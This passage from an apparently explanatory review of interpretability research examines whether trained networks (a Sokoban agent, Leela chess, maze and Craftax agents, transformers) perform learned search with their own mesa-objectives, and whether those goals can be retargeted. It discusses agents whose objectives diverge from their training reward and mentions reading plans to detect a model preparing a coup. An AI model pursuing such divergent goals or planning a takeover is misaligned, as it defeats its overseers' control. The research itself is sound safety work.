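The path channels don't match the training reward exactly. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so a good value function should favor the shorter of two routes to the same target. A route of 13 squares takes six more pushes than a route of seven, so it earns about 0.6 points less, ignoring any difference in how far the agent walks between pushes.

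When Taufeeque and colleagues wrote a shorter and a longer route into the agent's memory, the network kept the longer one if its signal was stronger when it reached the target. They concluded that the agent values finding a valid route quickly rather than finding a short one.

If this is right, the agent's objective differs from the one it was trained on. Alignment researchers worry about this kind of gap, although here it is harmless. But a crude search for short routes would produce the same result. The experiment shows that the network can select a route without comparing lengths, but not whether it has a different objective or pursues the original one imperfectly. The experiment also used a single level and a starting memory that the researchers had written. The step penalty clearly affects the agent in other ways, since agents stood still more often when trained with a smaller penalty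 for doing so.

### A goal without a place of its own

A more serious objection is that the agent may not represent its objective explicitly. Researchers haven't found any part of the network that represents a goal such as "every box on a target" separately from the procedure that pursues it. The goal seems to be built into the kernels that start routes at targets, stop them at walls and select the stronger route. The same activations serve as both the plan and its score. To make the agent push boxes into corners instead, researchers would probably have to change many of these kernels, as well as whatever helps the agent avoid dead ends.

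Evan Hubinger said in an interview on AXRP that once a model searches through many possibilities and selects some of them by a criterion, that criterion "has become an objective of sorts". The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues similarly defines the mesa-objective as the criterion the mesa-optimizer uses to select between possible outputs. By this standard, the strength of a route could count as the Sokoban agent's objective, even though no separate part of the network stores it.

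A very strict reading of "explicitly represented" might also exclude people. Someone deciding what to cook may consider three or four dishes, and nobody knows how to read a consistent objective function from that person's brain. Yet Hubinger and colleagues use humans as an example of mesa-optimizers produced by evolution. They contrast humans with plants, which they say carry out heuristics that evolution selected.

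Even on the looser reading, a system that only looks as if it has goals is not a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the "behavioral objective", which a system's behavior appears to optimize. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, in the trivial sense that it behaves like a bottle cap. The Sokoban agent would appear to have the objective of putting boxes on targets even if it were a collection of reflexes. The evidence for a mesa-objective is therefore the competition between routes inside the network, not the number of levels the agent solves.

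A system can also represent a target without searching for ways to reach it. *Selection vs Control* gives the example of a guided missile, which may track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from a formula. The missile explicitly represents its target, but it lacks a goal in the mesa-optimizer sense because it never selects among alternatives. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, does search but has no clearly separate goal.

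*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that a yes-or-no answer may not be very meaningful. It gives the example of a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move, who relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower calculation. These heuristics may include fragments of a search. The post predicts that neural networks will work similarly, with a messy collection of heuristics and search-like steps that gradually becomes more capable, and that even networks trained on mazes or chess won't repeatedly apply one clean procedure. The Sokoban agent does repeat the same kernels, but it is recurrent, and the post says its arguments would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence.

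How strictly to read the definition depends on what it is used for. The looser reading, which the Sokoban agent meets, is enough to raise the original safety concern, because a search can find effective routes to an unintended outcome even if its goal is built into every step. Retargeting requires a goal that researchers can replace without changing the search, and nobody has shown that the agent has one.

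### Planning for one kind of task

The Sokoban agent also plans for only one kind of task. It can handle new layouts, extra boxes and somewhat larger boards, but it always moves boxes to targets. Its transition model covers pushes and walls, and would not help with planning a trip or writing a program. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* expresses the same reservation about the maze network.

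This doesn't disqualify the agent, because the 2019 definition doesn't require a wide range of goals. One of the paper's examples of an optimizer is TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent whose designers built a tree search into its network. The paper suggests that training might produce a similar algorithm without anyone designing it. The Sokoban agent is evidence that something like this can happen.

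The Sokoban agent can plan about 50 steps ahead, but only in a world of boxes, targets and walls, which limits what we can learn from it about danger. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about objectives and optimization procedures that generalize to the real world. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* likewise treats long-term planning with potentially catastrophic consequences as more important than whether a network technically qualifies as a mesa-optimizer.

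### Why fitting examples is a weaker case

Von Oswald and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for transformers that fit a regression to examples in their prompt. In one respect, these networks match the definition more neatly than the Sokoban agent does, because the options are the regression's possible coefficients, the objective is the prediction error, and each step of gradient descent reduces that error.

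But the networks only predict the next number. They don't choose actions or work out their consequences, and Taufeeque and colleagues call this "hardly agentic behavior". The objective is also less explicit than the formula suggests, since a layer of linear attention doesn't need to compare the errors of different settings. Researchers can describe its calculation as optimization, but the network may have no separate quantity that it minimizes.

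*Clarifying mesa-optimization* raises a similar concern about the definition. One could argue that sparse linear regression searches according to an objective, or that an attention layer searches because it scans many inputs and weights some more heavily. According to the post, this is an unhelpful way to think about transformers, even if it technically fits the definition.

The evidence for gradient descent is also disputed. In the comments, a co-author of the post called it an initial hypothesis more than a finding. A reader answered with an experiment in which 12-layer transformers learned small neural networks from examples in the prompt. The transformers performed about as well as networks trained on the same examples for 5,000 steps of gradient descent, but similar performance doesn't identify the algorithm. A 12-layer transformer can't run 5,000 sequential steps of gradient descent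 in a single forward pass, so it must be doing something more efficient.

### What the chess result is worth for safety

Jenner considered the chess results scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety", though he said his co-authors might not share this view. Two of his aims were to find a simple, real example of learned search and to learn whether search arises naturally. He estimated that each accounted for only about 10% of his motivation, mainly because he never expected to find a search with a compact, explicit objective.

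The usual safety reasons for studying learned search, including retargeting, depend on such an objective. Jenner expected any search in Leela to be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics, and thought it could work without representing "win the game" anywhere. His team didn't look for a retargetable search, but he thought Leela was quite unlikely to have one.

He was also skeptical that a vague description of a network's algorithm would be useful by itself. Researchers might find a part of a model that matters for safety more easily with a probe than with a general account of how the model works.

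A commenter on the post replied that reading a model's plans could be valuable even without finding its objective. If the methods worked on future models that plan in the real world, researchers could see which future actions a model was preparing for, and so whether it was planning a coup. Jenner agreed that explicit objectives might matter less than he had suggested, but gave several reasons to doubt that the methods would transfer:

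- Chess favors look-ahead unusually strongly, and even in chess the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions than in the selected puzzles.
- The rules and states of chess are simple and known, so researchers can guess what a representation of a future move would look like.
- Strong chess engines show why a move is right. With a model acting in the real world, researchers might not have a single example where they knew the reason for its action.

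Jenner also said his results didn't show whether the network was trying to win or pursuing some other objective that usually goes along with winning. He was reasonably optimistic that much more work could answer this for Leela. When Filan asked about existential risk from AI, Jenner said the project's effect on reducing it was "probably not that amazing", and that planning in a language model might look very different.

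The rhyming studies partly answer the doubt about language models, because the same basic methods found planned words in these models. But rhyme gives researchers an advantage similar to the one they had in chess, because they already know roughly which future word to look for.

### Changing a plan, a preference or a goal

Researchers have made many edits that could loosely be called retargeting. Changing a plan means getting a network to reach the same goal by a different route, such as pushing a box around the other side of a wall. Changing a preference means altering how much weight the network gives to something, such as the safety of its king in chess. Changing a goal would mean getting the same search to pursue a different end, such as leaving every box beside a wall, while keeping much of its skill.

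Plans are the easiest to change. Bush and colleagues redirected boxes by editing the Sokoban agent's memory, and Taufeeque and colleagues later did the same by editing the path channels. Editing the channels for box moves made the agent take a different action chosen by the researchers in 86.3% of cases. These edits control what the agent does next, but they don't give it a new goal. In Bush and colleagues' experiments, the agent took the new route and still pushed the boxes onto targets.

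The steering experiments changed a preference by making Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network still played to win, or at least still did whatever it normally does that leads to wins.

When researchers added "green" to Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan for a line of poetry, the model often wrote a line leading up to that word. This looks more like inserting a goal, but the word was one part of a larger writing task, and the researchers hadn't shown that the model searched for a way to reach it.

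Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, came closer to editing a goal. They studied an agent that had learned to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so going to the cheese or the corner earned similar rewards. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes separated, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

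The researchers found that 11 channels in a layer halfway through the network tracked the cheese's location. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the point where it had to choose. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent toward a location the researchers chose.

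Mini and colleagues describe this as partially retargeting the policy. The agent was much harder to steer to some locations, especially those far from the path to the top-right corner, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any of the edits. The edits seem mainly to change where the network represents the cheese as being, as moving the cheese would, and don't make the agent seek something other than cheese. The experiments also don't show that the agent searches, so it may be closer to the guided missile than to a mesa-optimizer.

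*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a more direct attempt, inspired by Wentworth's proposal. The agent was a transformer with about five million weights, trained to play Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. Because the game has many possible goals, training on it might lead a network to develop a search that works for several of them. Probes could predict the agent's likely goals from its activations, but probes on the raw observations did equally well. Using the probes' weights to edit the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

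Editing the network's weights worked better. In the companion write-up *Searching for Goals*, the researchers trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows. They then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, were enough to make it as good at the new task as the retrained copy.

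This changed what the agent did over whole games, but it didn't redirect a search. The new weights came from training on the new task and seemed to strengthen reflexes the agent already had, such as attacking a cow when one was nearby. The study found no long-term reasoning that researchers could give a different goal, and no common set of weights that they could redirect to any goal.

A clearer test would use a goal that the agent never trained on. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* proposes training an agent to collect red and blue keys, then editing it to collect purple ones without retraining. This would be retargeting in Wentworth's sense if the agent had to search for a way to reach the keys and searched just as well for purple ones.

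No published experiment appears to have retargeted a learned search. The Sokoban agent does search, but *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* considers retargeting infeasible in its environment, where every level has the same goal. The Craftax agent had many possible goals, but the researchers found no search to retarget.
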